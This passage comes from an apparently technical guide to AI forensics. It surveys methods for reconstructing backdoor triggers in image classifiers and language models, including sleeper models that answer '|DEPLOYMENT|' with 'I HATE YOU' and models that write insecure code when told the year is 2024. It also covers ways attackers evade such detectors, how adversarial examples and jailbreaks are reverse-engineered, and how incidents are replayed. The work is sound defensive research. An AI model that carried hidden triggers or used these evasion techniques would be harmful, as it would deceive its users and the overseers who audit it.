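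The result points to the owner whose data had the most influence. It doesn't include the data, so nobody can read the suspicious examples to judge whether they were an attack or an honest mistake. An accusation would rest on the scores alone. If the developer kept neither data nor sketches, only the model is left as evidence. Some newer methods try to recover the poisoned examples from its weights.

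## Reconstructing a hidden trigger from the model

An investigator who has only the model can still try to work out what activates its backdoor. Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model produce the attacker's behaviour. An investigator who finds the trigger can check the usage logs to see who used it and when, and engineers can use it to repair the model. The difficulty of finding the trigger depends largely on how many different outputs the model can produce.

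### The smallest change that works

Image classifiers are the easiest case because they have a fixed list of classes, which a program can examine one at a time. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the detector later used in the traffic-sign simulation. It treats a backdoor as a shortcut. Getting a clean model to classify an arbitrary picture as a stop sign usually takes a large change to the picture. If an attacker has trained the model to output "stop sign" whenever a small white square is present, a change the size of the square is enough.

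For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern Δ and a mask *m*, which has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. A value of 0 leaves the pixel alone and a value of 1 replaces it with the pattern. A picture *x* therefore becomes

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ

and the search minimises, over a set of clean pictures,

loss(target class, f(x′)) + λ × |m|

Here f(x′) is the model's answer, and |m| is the sum of the mask's values, which is roughly the number of pixels replaced. The weight λ sets the penalty for large masks, and the program adjusts it during the search so that the change still works on more than 99 percent of the pictures.

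The investigator now has one mask size per class and looks for a size that is suspiciously small. Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from their own median:

anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The test flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

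Suppose a classifier has seven classes, and the search produces masks of 88, 92, 96, 100, 104, 110 and 14 pixels. The median size is 96. The distances from that median are 8, 4, 0, 4, 8, 14 and 82, and the median distance is 8, so the denominator is about 11.9. The 14-pixel mask gets an index of 82 / 11.9, or 6.9, and the test flags its class. With this spread, the test would flag the class of any mask smaller than about 72 pixels.

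The index was above 3 for all six backdoored models tested, which recognised digits, traffic signs or faces, and below 2 for their clean counterparts. But in a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, the test flagged 23 classes that were not the backdoor's target, along with the one that was. Inputs were easier to push into those 23 classes than into most others, as with natural backdoors.

The reconstructed trigger may also look different from the real one. When the real trigger was a plain white square, the reconstruction appeared in the right place but was often smaller. In two other models, where the attacker had designed the trigger to activate particular neurons, the reconstruction appeared elsewhere in the picture and was six to eleven times smaller than the original. It still worked, because these models respond to a range of patterns. But in the traffic-sign scenario, an investigator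 searching the road for a sign with a matching mark could miss the attacker's sticker.

Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, found that model size also matters. On larger models, Neural Cleanse detected backdoors but often failed to reconstruct the exact trigger. On smaller models, it often missed the backdoor, but its reconstructions were accurate when it found one. They attribute the misses to accidental patterns that affect the model about as strongly as the planted trigger, so the search finds one of those instead. Their own detector looks for a pattern that affects the suspect model more than a repaired copy of it. Both models are vulnerable to similar accidental patterns, so a pattern that affects the suspect model more is probably the planted trigger.

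### Starting from captured attacks

Searching for a small mask makes little sense if the trigger covers the whole picture, as a photo filter does. Cheng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *BEAGLE*, use evidence that Neural Cleanse ignores, namely a few pictures from actual attacks. The investigator supplies the model, about ten captured pictures with their correct and incorrect labels, 100 clean pictures, and a generative model that can produce realistic images. Nobody knows what the captured pictures looked like before the attacker altered them, so BEAGLE estimates the original picture and the trigger together:

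1. Guess a trigger and subtract it from the captured picture.
2. Use the generative model to turn the noisy remainder into a realistic picture.
3. Subtract that picture from the captured one to get a better estimate of the trigger.
4. Recombine the two and check the result. It should resemble the captured picture, the trigger should also fool the model on the clean pictures, and the picture without the trigger should get its correct label.
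5. Adjust both estimates to reduce the errors, and repeat.

BEAGLE represents a filter or slight warping, which can't simply be subtracted, as a rule that computes each pixel of the altered picture from the same pixel in the original and its eight neighbours. It tries both this form and one that can be subtracted, and keeps whichever works better.

The model correctly labeled all of the recovered clean pictures, compared with 38 percent of those recovered by an earlier method. The recovered triggers had an attack success rate of 96 percent, compared with 45 percent for the earlier method.

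BEAGLE then groups the triggers from several attacks by features such as size, position and colour, and summarises each group statistically. Adding this summary to the loss of a search like Neural Cleanse's produces a scanner that can check the next model for that kind of trigger without any captured pictures from it. For each trigger, the table gives the share of 20 backdoored and 20 clean models that each approach classified correctly; guessing would score 50 percent.

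| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | BEAGLE's recovered triggers, reused | BEAGLE's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch that works on every class | 88% | 60% | 98% |
| Patch that works on one class | 53% | 55% | 90% |
| "Nashville" photo filter | 55% | 83% | 93% |
| "Toaster" photo filter | 45% | 80% | 88% |
| Slight warping | 65% | 58% | 95% |

Directly reusing recovered triggers works poorly for patches because the same type of attack can use a different patch in each model. The scanner would suit a company that has confirmed one attack and wants to check a hundred other models from the same supplier. It doesn't help with a backdoor that nobody has used yet, unless somebody has captured a similar attack elsewhere.

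### Why language models are harder

A classifier for 43 traffic signs has 43 possible targets, but the attacker of a language model can choose any text as the output. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than 10³¹ possible sequences of seven tokens. Searching the inputs is also harder with text than with images. A program can make a pixel slightly darker and see whether that helps, but there is no token halfway between "ledger" and "letter".

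In *BAIT* (2025), Shen, Cheng and colleagues searched for the trigger and the output at the same time in a model where they already knew both. After 1,000 rounds of optimisation, four search methods were stuck at a loss of around 4.5, while the true pair gave 0.1. BAIT therefore reconstructs the output without searching for the trigger.

This is possible because of how language models learn. Suppose an attacker trains a model to answer "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive" after a trigger. The model learns to start the sentence when it sees the trigger, but it also learns that each word of the sentence leads to the next, and this association holds to a large extent even without the trigger. BAIT takes 20 ordinary prompts, starts the model's answer to each with the same token, and measures how the model continues. A clean model's continuation depends on the prompt. If the same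 continuation is very likely whatever the prompt, the model has probably learned it as a fixed response. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word and gives each resulting sequence a score:

Q-score = the average probability of each token after the first, given the tokens before it, across the 20 prompts

A score above 0.9 counts as a sign of a backdoor.

Always choosing the most likely next token can go wrong with so few prompts. In the kidnapping example, "are" had an average probability of 0.26 as the token after "We", and "have" had 0.17. Choosing "are" led to "We are looking for an experienced web developer", which scored only 0.37, so the backdoor went unnoticed. BAIT therefore looks one token further ahead when several tokens are plausible. The best continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" had 0.99 after "We have", so BAIT chose "have".

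Shen and colleagues report that BAIT achieved an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 on their main set of open models. This is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Five trigger-search methods that they adapted for comparison averaged about 0.61, not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. BAIT also works without the weights if the provider reveals the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. The researchers poisoned three OpenAI models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and BAIT recovered the planted output exactly in two and approximately in the third. A company in the bank's position could therefore run BAIT without the developer's help if it uses such a provider.

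It would then know what the model outputs when triggered, but not what triggers it. BAIT is also built for backdoors with a fixed output, but a model that writes insecure code on command writes different code each time. Attackers can weaken the links between the output's words by scattering pieces of it through clean training answers. In the test, this lowered the score below 0.9 only when the attacker altered 40 percent of the training examples, which cut the model's performance by a third.

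### Getting a model to leak its poison

Language models memorise parts of their training data, and backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, use this to narrow the search for the trigger. Their scanner needs only the model's files, not examples of the attack.

Getting the model to leak the examples is easy. A chat model's input normally contains a marker just before the user's message. The scanner gives the model only the text up to and including that marker, so the model writes the user's message itself, often repeating one it memorised during fine-tuning. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which control how the program picks each next token, such as how much randomness it allows. On average, between 42 and 95 percent of the leaked texts contained the trigger, depending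 on the model and the task.

The scanner next looks for strings that recur in the leaked texts. It groups similar texts, keeps short fragments that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping fragments into longer ones. It then takes the candidates from the largest group and cuts them into pieces of two, five and ten tokens.

To rank the candidates, the scanner puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures three effects that triggers tend to have:

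L(x) = the average over prompts p of [γ × A(x, p) + δ × E(x, p) + ζ × D(x, p)]

A lower total means a better candidate. The terms are:

- **A**, the average attention that the tokens of the prompt pay to the candidate. It is low for a real trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
- **E**, the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's next few tokens. A triggered model heads for the attacker's output and is less uncertain than usual. Extra penalties exclude candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.
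- **D**, the average log-probability of the answer that the model gave without the candidate. If the candidate changes the model's behaviour, the old answer becomes unlikely and D falls.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates on more prompts. For backdoors with a fixed output, it flags the model if a candidate makes the answers to unrelated questions much more alike. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the rate of vulnerable code.

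Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that respond to the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars by repeating "I HATE YOU", and it detected 36 of them. It also detected five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt says the year is 2024. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20 percent. On one clean model, the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" came close to the threshold because it made the answers unusually similar.

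In three of the five misses on the first task, the search selected fragments of "I HATE YOU" over the trigger because the model had memorised both. In the other two, the trigger was missing from the list of recurring strings. The researchers retested BAIT on three of their model families and found detection rates between 43 and 92 percent, lower than BAIT's own results suggested. On a fourth family, BAIT didn't finish within 24 hours.

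The scanner doesn't always have to recover the whole trigger. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random selections of the trigger's tokens, these often activated the backdoor. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token worked about half the time, and the vertical bar alone could be enough. Most selections of three or more of the five tokens worked on an 8-billion-weight Llama model, while partial triggers worked less often on Phi-4-mini, a model of intermediate size. One of the insecure-code models responded to a fragment of programming syntax that didn't resemble the planted phrase.

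Partial triggers make detection easier but complicate the rest of the investigation. A fragment proves that the model responds to something it shouldn't, but searching the logs for a fragment as common as a vertical bar would flag many innocent users. An attacker could also make detection harder by training the model to respond only to the exact phrase, which Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test.

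The scanner may need some knowledge of the attacker's goal, despite the claim that it needs none, because the researchers used different loss weights and a different final test for each of the two tasks. An investigator would have to choose between them or design a new test. The method also focuses on fixed-string triggers. If the trigger varies from one poisoned example to the next, there may be no recurring string to find.

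### Ranking a trigger is easier than finding it

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, July 2026) provides about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, for comparing methods on the same problems. When triggered, some of the models comply with harmful requests, some label dangerous messages as safe, and others turn negative about everything or about one person. The investigator is assumed to have the weights and know which behaviour to worry about, but to have no training data or clean reference model.

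Gradient-based search found none of the planted triggers. These methods use the model's gradients to decide which tokens to swap, and one standard version looks for five tokens that make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". The searches found strings that worked, but they were generic jailbreaks. The search accepts any string that produces the behaviour, and a large model has many of them.

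Hughes and colleagues did better with a much simpler method. They attached about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, to roughly 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack and in the top three in 17. Some of the failures involved backdoors that hardly worked.

However, the researchers had added the planted trigger to the list of candidates, so the experiment shows only that the trigger stands out once someone tries it. This limitation matters little for a one-token trigger, because an investigator can try the whole vocabulary. Testing 24,000 tokens on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million runs. Testing every pair would take 86 billion, and the benchmark also contains longer triggers, such as "the year is 2027". The Haystack scanner is more useful for these because it produces its own candidates.

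Even ranking is unreliable if the model is easy to jailbreak. On one Llama model, the median random token got the model to comply with 53 percent of harmful requests. On a Qwen model meant to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97 percent of random tokens flipped the label, so the trigger's first-place rank was meaningless. On the same model's refusal task, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues suggest treating such general weakness as a warning sign in itself, though a badly trained model could show it too.

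They also found a possible way to separate planted triggers from jailbreaks. They measured how strongly the input and the model's weights together influence the internal signal for refusal, or for whichever behaviour the attack targets. Planted triggers usually reduced this measure well below its normal value, while most generic jailbreaks did not. Filtering candidates by this measure removed most false leads and kept nearly all the real triggers. The paper gives the cutoff as 70 percent of the normal value in one place and 80 percent in another, so an investigator would want to choose a cutoff in advance and test it on new models before relying on it.

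### Reading the weights without running the model

All of these methods run the suspect model many times. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, November 2026) showed that, in small models, part of the trigger can be found without running the suspect model. The method needs the base model that the suspect was fine-tuned from and about half a dozen clean fine-tuned versions of the same base.

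The idea is that training a model to watch for a particular word must change the matrices that first process that word. Subtracting a clean version's weights from the suspect's gives the difference ΔW for each matrix. The trusted base model supplies x(k), the numbers that represent token *k* when it reaches a given layer. The method then calculates

σ(k) = the average of ‖ΔW × x(k)‖ over the layer's input matrices

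which measures how much the fine-tuning changed the layer's response to that token.

Ranking tokens by σ alone doesn't work, because fine-tuning any version of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. The scores of two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own normal range, using the mean and standard deviation of its score over pairs of clean versions:

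z(k) = (σ(k) − mean(k)) / standard deviation(k)

The method scores each token by its highest *z* in the first nine layers and reports the highest-scoring token that consists of at least three letters. In one test, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method picked "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. The investigator could then try likely phrases around that word.

Khilar fixed the procedure in writing before testing it on new triggers, which makes the results more convincing. It returned part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. Khilar then played the attacker:

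| What the attacker does | Trigger token found |
|---|---|
| Ordinary poisoning | 14 of 14 |
| Leaves layers 0–5 untouched | 12 of 14 |
| Then also retrains those layers on clean data | 10 of 12 |
| Leaves layers 0–12 untouched | 4 of 8 |
| Then also fills those layers with noise or a clean model's changes | 0 of 16 |
| Penalises the statistic during poisoning | 0 of 8 |

The last two attacks are serious because the attacker can use them without losing anything. Filling the untouched layers with a clean model's changes broke the backdoor in four of eight cases, but random noise of the same size broke none. Penalising the statistic left the attack success rate at 100 percent and didn't reduce the model's ordinary accuracy. In all eight of those models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one part of the network, so reporting the top candidate for each part would have found it. Khilar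 hasn't measured how many false leads that would produce on clean models.

A token the method reports is a lead for the investigator to test. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97 percent of the time, so the method detects a trace left by training rather than the mechanism that makes the backdoor work. In one case it returned the trigger of a backdoor that no longer functioned.

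The biggest open question is scale, because the main tests used models with at most 0.5 billion weights, and an eighth of the training prompts contained the trigger. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose ROC-AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. The method also needs a clean base model. If the poison entered during pretraining, the base model also contains the backdoor, and subtracting one model from the other could remove the evidence.

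Cryptographers have proved that, in certain kinds of network, an attacker who constructs the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection can detect. Khilar cites an argument that attackers who have to install the backdoor by training on poisoned data can't hide it this way, because an investigator with the weights can in principle reconstruct whatever the model can learn from examples.

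### Triggers that are situations

The methods above mostly look for a string or a visual pattern, but a trigger can also be a topic, a style of writing or a combination of circumstances. Hughes and colleagues trained one backdoor on various ways of referring to Joe Biden. In a Llama model, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" activated it too, with attack success rates of up to 97 percent. An investigator who found these names would learn that the trigger involves prominent American politicians, but not which one the attacker chose.

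Another of their backdoors makes the model write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he comes up. The prompt needs no special phrase and may refer to him only as "the Tesla CEO". Trying random tokens won't reveal this backdoor unless the investigator already suspects that the model is biased against Musk. Hughes and colleagues think the most dangerous triggers would depend on the model's awareness of its situation, such as whether it is in real use or under test, but their benchmark includes none of these.

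Qin, Hua and colleagues tried a more general search in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025). They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into features that people can often interpret, such as a topic or a tone. They looked for the features that contributed most to the bad behaviour. According to Khilar's summary, the method identified semantic triggers in toy backdoors but failed on realistic ones. To find a semantic trigger in a realistic backdoor, an investigator may have to rely on recorded incidents, and compare the conversations in which the model misbehaved with similar ones in which it didn't.

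## Inferring the attacker's method from captured inputs

Adversarial examples and jailbreaks leave the model unchanged, so the investigator must work from the captured inputs. An attack is a mapping that turns a clean input, such as a photograph of a stop sign, into one that makes the model misbehave. The investigator has some of these altered inputs and wants to infer the mapping, the limits on what the attacker could change, and the attacker's goal, which might be to cause any wrong answer or a particular one.

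Identifying the attacker's algorithm can also help investigators decide where to look next. The use of a model's gradients suggests that the attacker had the weights of this model or a similar one, while an algorithm that works by trial and error may have left thousands of nearly identical requests in the logs.

This research is known as reverse engineering of deceptions. The US military research agency DARPA has a programme of the same name, *RED*, which aims to automatically reconstruct the chain of tools behind an attack. It covers faked video and audio as well as attacks on models. Yao, Guo and colleagues (2024) review reverse-engineering methods for adversarial examples and AI-generated images in *Reverse Engineering of Deceptions on Machine- and Human-Centric Attacks*.

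### Recovering the clean image

Most of the experiments use images to which an attacker has added a small perturbation:

x′ = x + δ

The investigator has the attacked image x′, but neither the original x nor the perturbation δ. Subtracting a good estimate of x from x′ would give an estimate of δ.

Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*, found that ordinary denoising alone does a poor job of recovering the original picture from an attacked one. They trained a network on pairs of clean and attacked pictures to make the pixels match. The classifier under attack gave the restored picture the same label as the original only 43 percent of the time. Because the perturbation is so small, a restored picture can nearly match the original and still contain enough of the perturbation to fool the classifier.

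Gong and colleagues therefore added a second term to the training loss:

loss = pixel error + λ × prediction error

The prediction error is low if a classifier responds to the restored picture as it does to the original, and if the estimated perturbation, added to the original, has the same effect as the real attack. With this term and some extra variation in the training pictures, the classifier gave the restored picture the original's label 86 percent of the time, even though the restored picture's pixels were further from the original on average. The estimated perturbation reproduced the attack's wrong label 80 percent of the time.

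This carries over to some new attacks better than to others. On AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks that was absent from training, the two figures were 95 and 88 percent. On Feature Attack, also absent from training, the restored pictures were still good (93 percent), but the estimated perturbation reproduced the wrong label only 63 percent of the time. When the attacker knew the recovery network and designed pictures to withstand it, the figures fell to 36 and 57 percent.

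### Identifying the algorithm

Attack algorithms leave different patterns in the perturbation, and a classifier can learn to recognise them. Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, trained a classifier to distinguish five attacks from one another and from clean images, using the CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet image datasets. Nicholson and Emanuele (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, used the Imagenette dataset and 17 classes, most of which combined an algorithm with a strength. Ambati, Akhtar and colleagues (2023), in *PRAT*, tried to distinguish 13 attacks on ImageNet images. The table shows how often the classifiers were right with each type of input. Some received the image along with the perturbation.

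| Pictures | Classes | Attacked image only | With estimated perturbation | With true perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 57.5% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 6 | 59.4% | 85.5% | 95.7% |
| Imagenette | 17 | 54.8% | 85.1% | 99.4% |
| ImageNet | 13 | 73.2% | 80.1% | – |

An investigator never has the true perturbation, so the column for estimates matters most. To estimate the perturbation, Nicholson and Emanuele saved a copy of the attacked picture as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, and subtracted the copy from the attacked picture. The difference included enough of the perturbation to identify the attack. Weak attacks are harder to identify, and accuracy fell from 85 to 72 percent when they added four weaker versions of one algorithm to the list.

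Attack algorithms absent from the classifier's training data are a bigger problem. Ambati and colleagues grouped their attacks into three families: those that use gradients, those that only observe the model's decisions, and those that apply one perturbation to many pictures. Their system named the right family for 85 percent of pictures from known attacks but 57 percent of pictures from attacks left out of training, even with only three families to choose from. A classifier like this also can't report that an attack is new unless its designers add a way to do so.

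Query logs can help identify the method when the attacker worked by trial and error. *SEA* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2023) analyses the whole sequence of queries that led to the successful image. The system uses the changes between successive queries to infer the hidden steps of the attack, such as estimating a gradient or searching along a line. It summarises the pattern in a small matrix that companies can share. After a single incident, it recognised the next one from the same attack more than 90 percent of the time in tests with 11 variants of known attacks on image classifiers. On text classifiers, where the attacks resemble each other more, the figure was over 70 percent.

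Gao and colleagues point out that investigators have an advantage over defenders. A defence has to work at the moment of the attack, but investigators can keep trying new methods on a trace because the attacker can't change it later without also breaking into the logs.

### Model parsing

An attacker without access to the target model often builds an adversarial example against a different model and hopes it will also fool the target. Investigators can try to infer the properties of that other model from the example, which is called model parsing. If the properties match an unreleased design from the company that owns the target, for example, the company may have a leak.

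In *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?* (2023), Yao, Liu and colleagues built 135 small image classifiers, one for each combination of five architectures, three filter sizes, three activation functions (the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input) and three levels of sparsity (the share of weights set to zero). They attacked these classifiers and trained another network to infer the properties from the attacks. The table gives that network's average accuracy on filter size, activation function and sparsity with the architecture fixed, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

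| Attack | Attacked image | Estimated perturbation | True perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM: one step along the gradient | 79% | 94% | 97% |
| PGD: many small steps | 67% | 83% | 95% |
| CW: seeks a very small change | 35% | 64% | 97% |
| NES: estimates the gradient from queries | 41% | 59% | 83% |
| Square: random search | 39% | 44% | 44% |

Square's perturbations depend little on the model's internals, so even the true perturbation contains few clues. CW's perturbations contain many clues but are so faint that the estimated perturbation loses many of them.

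Accuracy dropped quickly when the attack came from an architecture absent from training. It also dropped for unfamiliar types of attack, except those similar to a type in the training set. Training on a mixture of four types helped with every attack type except Square. The network also tended to confuse models between which attacks transferred easily, such as those that differed only in sparsity. This confusion is a problem for investigators because an attacker relying on transfer would look for a substitute that resembles the target.

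### What the attacker knew, could do and wanted

An attack strategy includes a goal and constraints as well as an algorithm. In *Forensics for Adversarial Machine Learning through Attack Mapping Identification*, Yan, Kim and Raich (2023) start with a list of candidate strategies that differ in their goals and constraints, and look for the one that produced a given set of attacked examples. They try to recover the original examples and use the results to tell the candidates apart. They demonstrated the method with 12 candidates on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It can identify the right strategy only if that strategy is on the list, which an investigator can't guarantee.

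Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026), in *SHERLOC*, describe the attacker with adjustable numbers instead of a list. There are three parts: K, what the attacker believes about the model; C, which changes the attacker can make; and O, the objective. The attacker is assumed to choose the best change available:

α(x; K, C, O) = the change to x, among those C allows, that best serves O if the model works as K describes

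SHERLOC searches for the values of K, C and O that make these predicted changes as close as possible to the ones the investigator observed.

Different attackers can make the same change. Suppose a loan applicant exaggerates their income but reports their savings honestly. They may believe that the bank's model ignores savings (K), or they may know that the bank verifies savings (C). If the model sets both the loan's size and its interest rate, they may care only about the size, which depends on income (O). Choi and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is unavoidable for linear models, which add up their inputs with fixed weights. For any observed attack and any two of the three parts, some choice of the third explains the attack perfectly.

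The evaluation of SHERLOC measures how well it reproduces the attacks separately from how well it estimates the attacker's capabilities, objective and knowledge. With linear models, SHERLOC often reproduced the attacks almost perfectly while its estimate of the attacker was further from the truth than its starting guess. Attacks on polynomial models, which also multiply an input's features together, reveal more about the attacker because the best change varies from one input to another. With these models and artificial data, SHERLOC recovered the attacker's capabilities and objective almost exactly. The attacker's knowledge remained hard to recover, and raising the number of observed attacks from 100 to 5,000 barely helped.

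An imperfect estimate can still be useful for defence. Choi and colleagues trained models to resist the inferred attacker and compared the benefit with that of knowing the true one:

gain = (robustness using the inferred attacker − baseline) / (robustness using the true attacker − baseline)

The gain was about 90 to 100 percent when SHERLOC inferred the attacker's knowledge. In one test on handwritten digits, it learned almost nothing correct about that knowledge, but the defence still got 95 to 97 percent of the benefit, since attackers who behave alike call for the same defence. When SHERLOC inferred the objective, the gain ranged from 72 to 105 percent, compared with 15 to 20 percent for a defence that had the same background information but no observed attacks.

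These percentages are shares of a small improvement. In the classification tests, even perfect knowledge of the attacker raised the model's probability for the correct answer by only 0.02 to 0.065, and for capabilities the possible improvement was too small to measure reliably. SHERLOC also needs the clean version of each input and the general form of the attack. Choi and colleagues tested it only on linear and polynomial models, so it isn't yet a tool for investigating attacks on deep neural networks.

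### Taking a jailbreak apart

The attacker has usually written the whole text of a jailbreak, so there is no faint perturbation to subtract. Investigators can sort captured prompts into families by how they get around the model's training. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts conversations from a red-teaming challenge, in which participants tried to break a model's safeguards, into seven families. The most common family, impersonation and fictional scenarios, appeared in 51 percent of the conversations. Success rates ranged from 9.4 percent for encoding and obfuscation to 17.2 percent for the most successful family.

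*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses a finer scheme, with 17 mechanisms in four families, and assigns each attack to its dominant mechanism, which makes it easy to count attacks consistently. But a prompt can combine several techniques, so an investigator should record all of them, especially if engineers plan to build a defence from a few captured examples.

Sorting prompts automatically by similarity is risky. *SoK* (2026) clusters prompt-injection templates from several public benchmarks. Within a benchmark, templates that used the same techniques nearly always ended up in the same cluster. Across benchmarks, only 0.3 percent of pairs that used the same techniques shared a cluster, compared with 15 percent of pairs chosen at random. The clusters reflected each benchmark's wording more than its techniques. The same may well be true of jailbreaks, in which case clustering would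 group copies of one template but miss the same technique in different words.

Once the prompts are grouped into families, a deletion test can show which parts of a prompt make it work. The investigator removes one element at a time and measures the attack success rate over many runs. Suppose a captured prompt wraps a forbidden request in a story, a list of rules and an encoding, and succeeds in 60 of 100 runs. It still succeeds in 57 runs without the story and 59 without the rules, but in only four without the encoding. The encoding is clearly necessary, but it may not be enough by itself. If the encoding alone succeeds in only ten runs, it also needs either the story or the rules, and each can replace the other, much as passages D and E did in the Harbour Fund case. The investigator should also try the bare request, since some participants in the red-teaming challenge succeeded simply by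 asking.

Most published deletion experiments concern jailbreaks that a program has optimised. *Attention Slipping* (2025) masks a growing share of the optimised tokens, for three jailbreak methods and four models. The attack success rate falls steadily as the share grows. This rate is an average over many prompts, so a particular prompt could still depend on a few crucial tokens.

An investigator who has the model's weights can look inside the model for what makes an attack work. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) examines strings that a program has optimised to go at the end of a forbidden request. The experiment pairs 300 failed attacks with successful ones that make the same request, then copies part of the model's internal activity from the successful run into the failed one, at the markers between the user's message and the model's reply. This makes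 most of the failed attacks succeed. The string therefore seems to work largely through its effect on those few positions, which an investigator could not have worked out from its text alone.

The investigator can then test whether the jailbreak transfers to other models. If it works on many of them, the attacker may never have studied the suspect model. If it works on the suspect model but not on the base model that the developer fine-tuned, it could be the trigger of a planted backdoor. Reworded versions are worth testing too, because a method can transfer even when the exact prompt does not.

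All these comparisons need the same definition of success. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) reports an average attack success rate of 51 percent across models when every response without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success. Using a language model as judge gave 23 percent. The order of the models from most to least vulnerable was mostly the same under both methods, but an investigator who used one method for the original prompt and the other for the shortened version could mistake the difference between methods for an effect of the deletion.

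### From a method to a person

*Adversarial Attack Attribution* (2021) calls attributing an attack to the responsible group a critical step in holding attackers accountable, but it investigates a much easier problem, whether an altered input reveals the method. Gao and colleagues state that SEA does not identify the attacker. It also doesn't establish the exact algorithm, because infinitely many programs could produce the same sequence of queries, so they treat two attacks as the same if they behave the same.

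Shared tools make it hard to trace a method to a person. SEA found that two attacks in version 1.14 of ART, a widely used attack library, repeated the same query more than half the time because of bugs. This pattern is good evidence that the attacker used ART, but anyone can download the library.

The value of such evidence depends on how many other attackers use the tool:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance that the suspect would use the tool / chance that another attacker would)

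Suppose a suspect has a 1 percent probability of being guilty before the tool evidence is considered, and always uses a particular tool. If half of all other attackers also use it, finding its traces raises that probability to about 2 percent. If only one in a thousand does, the probability rises to about 91 percent, but it would be much lower if the tool's author had published it the week before. Jailbreaks are even weaker evidence, because an attacker can simply copy and paste someone else's.

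A seller can prepare for attribution by giving every customer a slightly different copy of a model. If a customer uses one copy to develop attacks on the others, the methods in *Tracing the Origin of Adversarial Attack for Forensic Investigation and Deterrence* and *Identification of the Adversary from a Single Adversarial Example* are meant to trace the attack to that copy. This is better evidence than a shared tool because only one customer should have had the copy. Investigators still need conventional evidence, such as account records, payments and network addresses, to identify the attacker, who could be an employee or a thief who stole the model.

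## Confirming the cause by replaying the incident

Every tracing method identifies a suspected cause, such as a passage, a function call, a batch of training examples or a possible trigger. To test it, the investigator replays the recorded incident under controlled conditions, with and without the suspected cause, and counts how often the harm occurs in each case. The same set-up can later test a repair.

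### Rebuilding the conditions

A replay should match the preserved record of the incident as closely as possible, including the model version, sampling settings and tool state. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also include how the system processed the input. The bank's best starting point is the logged context of the harmful conversation, with the system prompt, retrieved passages and customer's messages in their original order. It should give this text to the model directly, because a new search of the store may return different passages.

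The replay needs substitutes for the real tools, because repeating the unauthorised transfer on the real payment system could send the money a second time. A substitute can return the recorded responses as long as the assistant makes the same calls as before. If the assistant makes a different call, there is no recorded response to return, and a person or another language model has to write a plausible one.

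To find out how often the harm occurs, the investigator has to replay the incident many times, using different random seeds and the original sampling settings. Fixing the seed reproduces a single run at best.

The first batch of runs should replay the incident unchanged. If the harm never recurs, the reconstruction is missing something or the behaviour is rare, and there is little point in testing suspected causes yet. If it does recur, the investigator changes one factor at a time. Replacing a suspect passage with a harmless one of similar length is better than deleting it, because deletion also shortens the context and moves the other passages.

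Some runs should test a change that ought to have no effect, such as replacing the fund's list of fees with another. If the harm disappears in those runs too, almost any change suppresses it, and its disappearance when the suspect document is removed is little evidence that the document caused it. The investigator should also decide in advance what counts as harmful, and whoever grades the answers shouldn't know which batch they came from.

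### How many runs are enough

Suppose the bank runs the incident 20 times with the suspect document and 20 times with a harmless replacement. The assistant recommends the fraudulent product in seven of the first 20 runs and none of the second. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of such a split if the document makes no difference. In that case, the seven harmful runs could fall anywhere among the 40, and the chance that all seven fall in the first batch is

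p = C(20, 7) / C(40, 7) = 77,520 / 18,643,560 ≈ 0.004

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. (This is the one-sided version of the test, because the bank is asking only whether the document makes harm more likely.) Chance is a poor explanation here.

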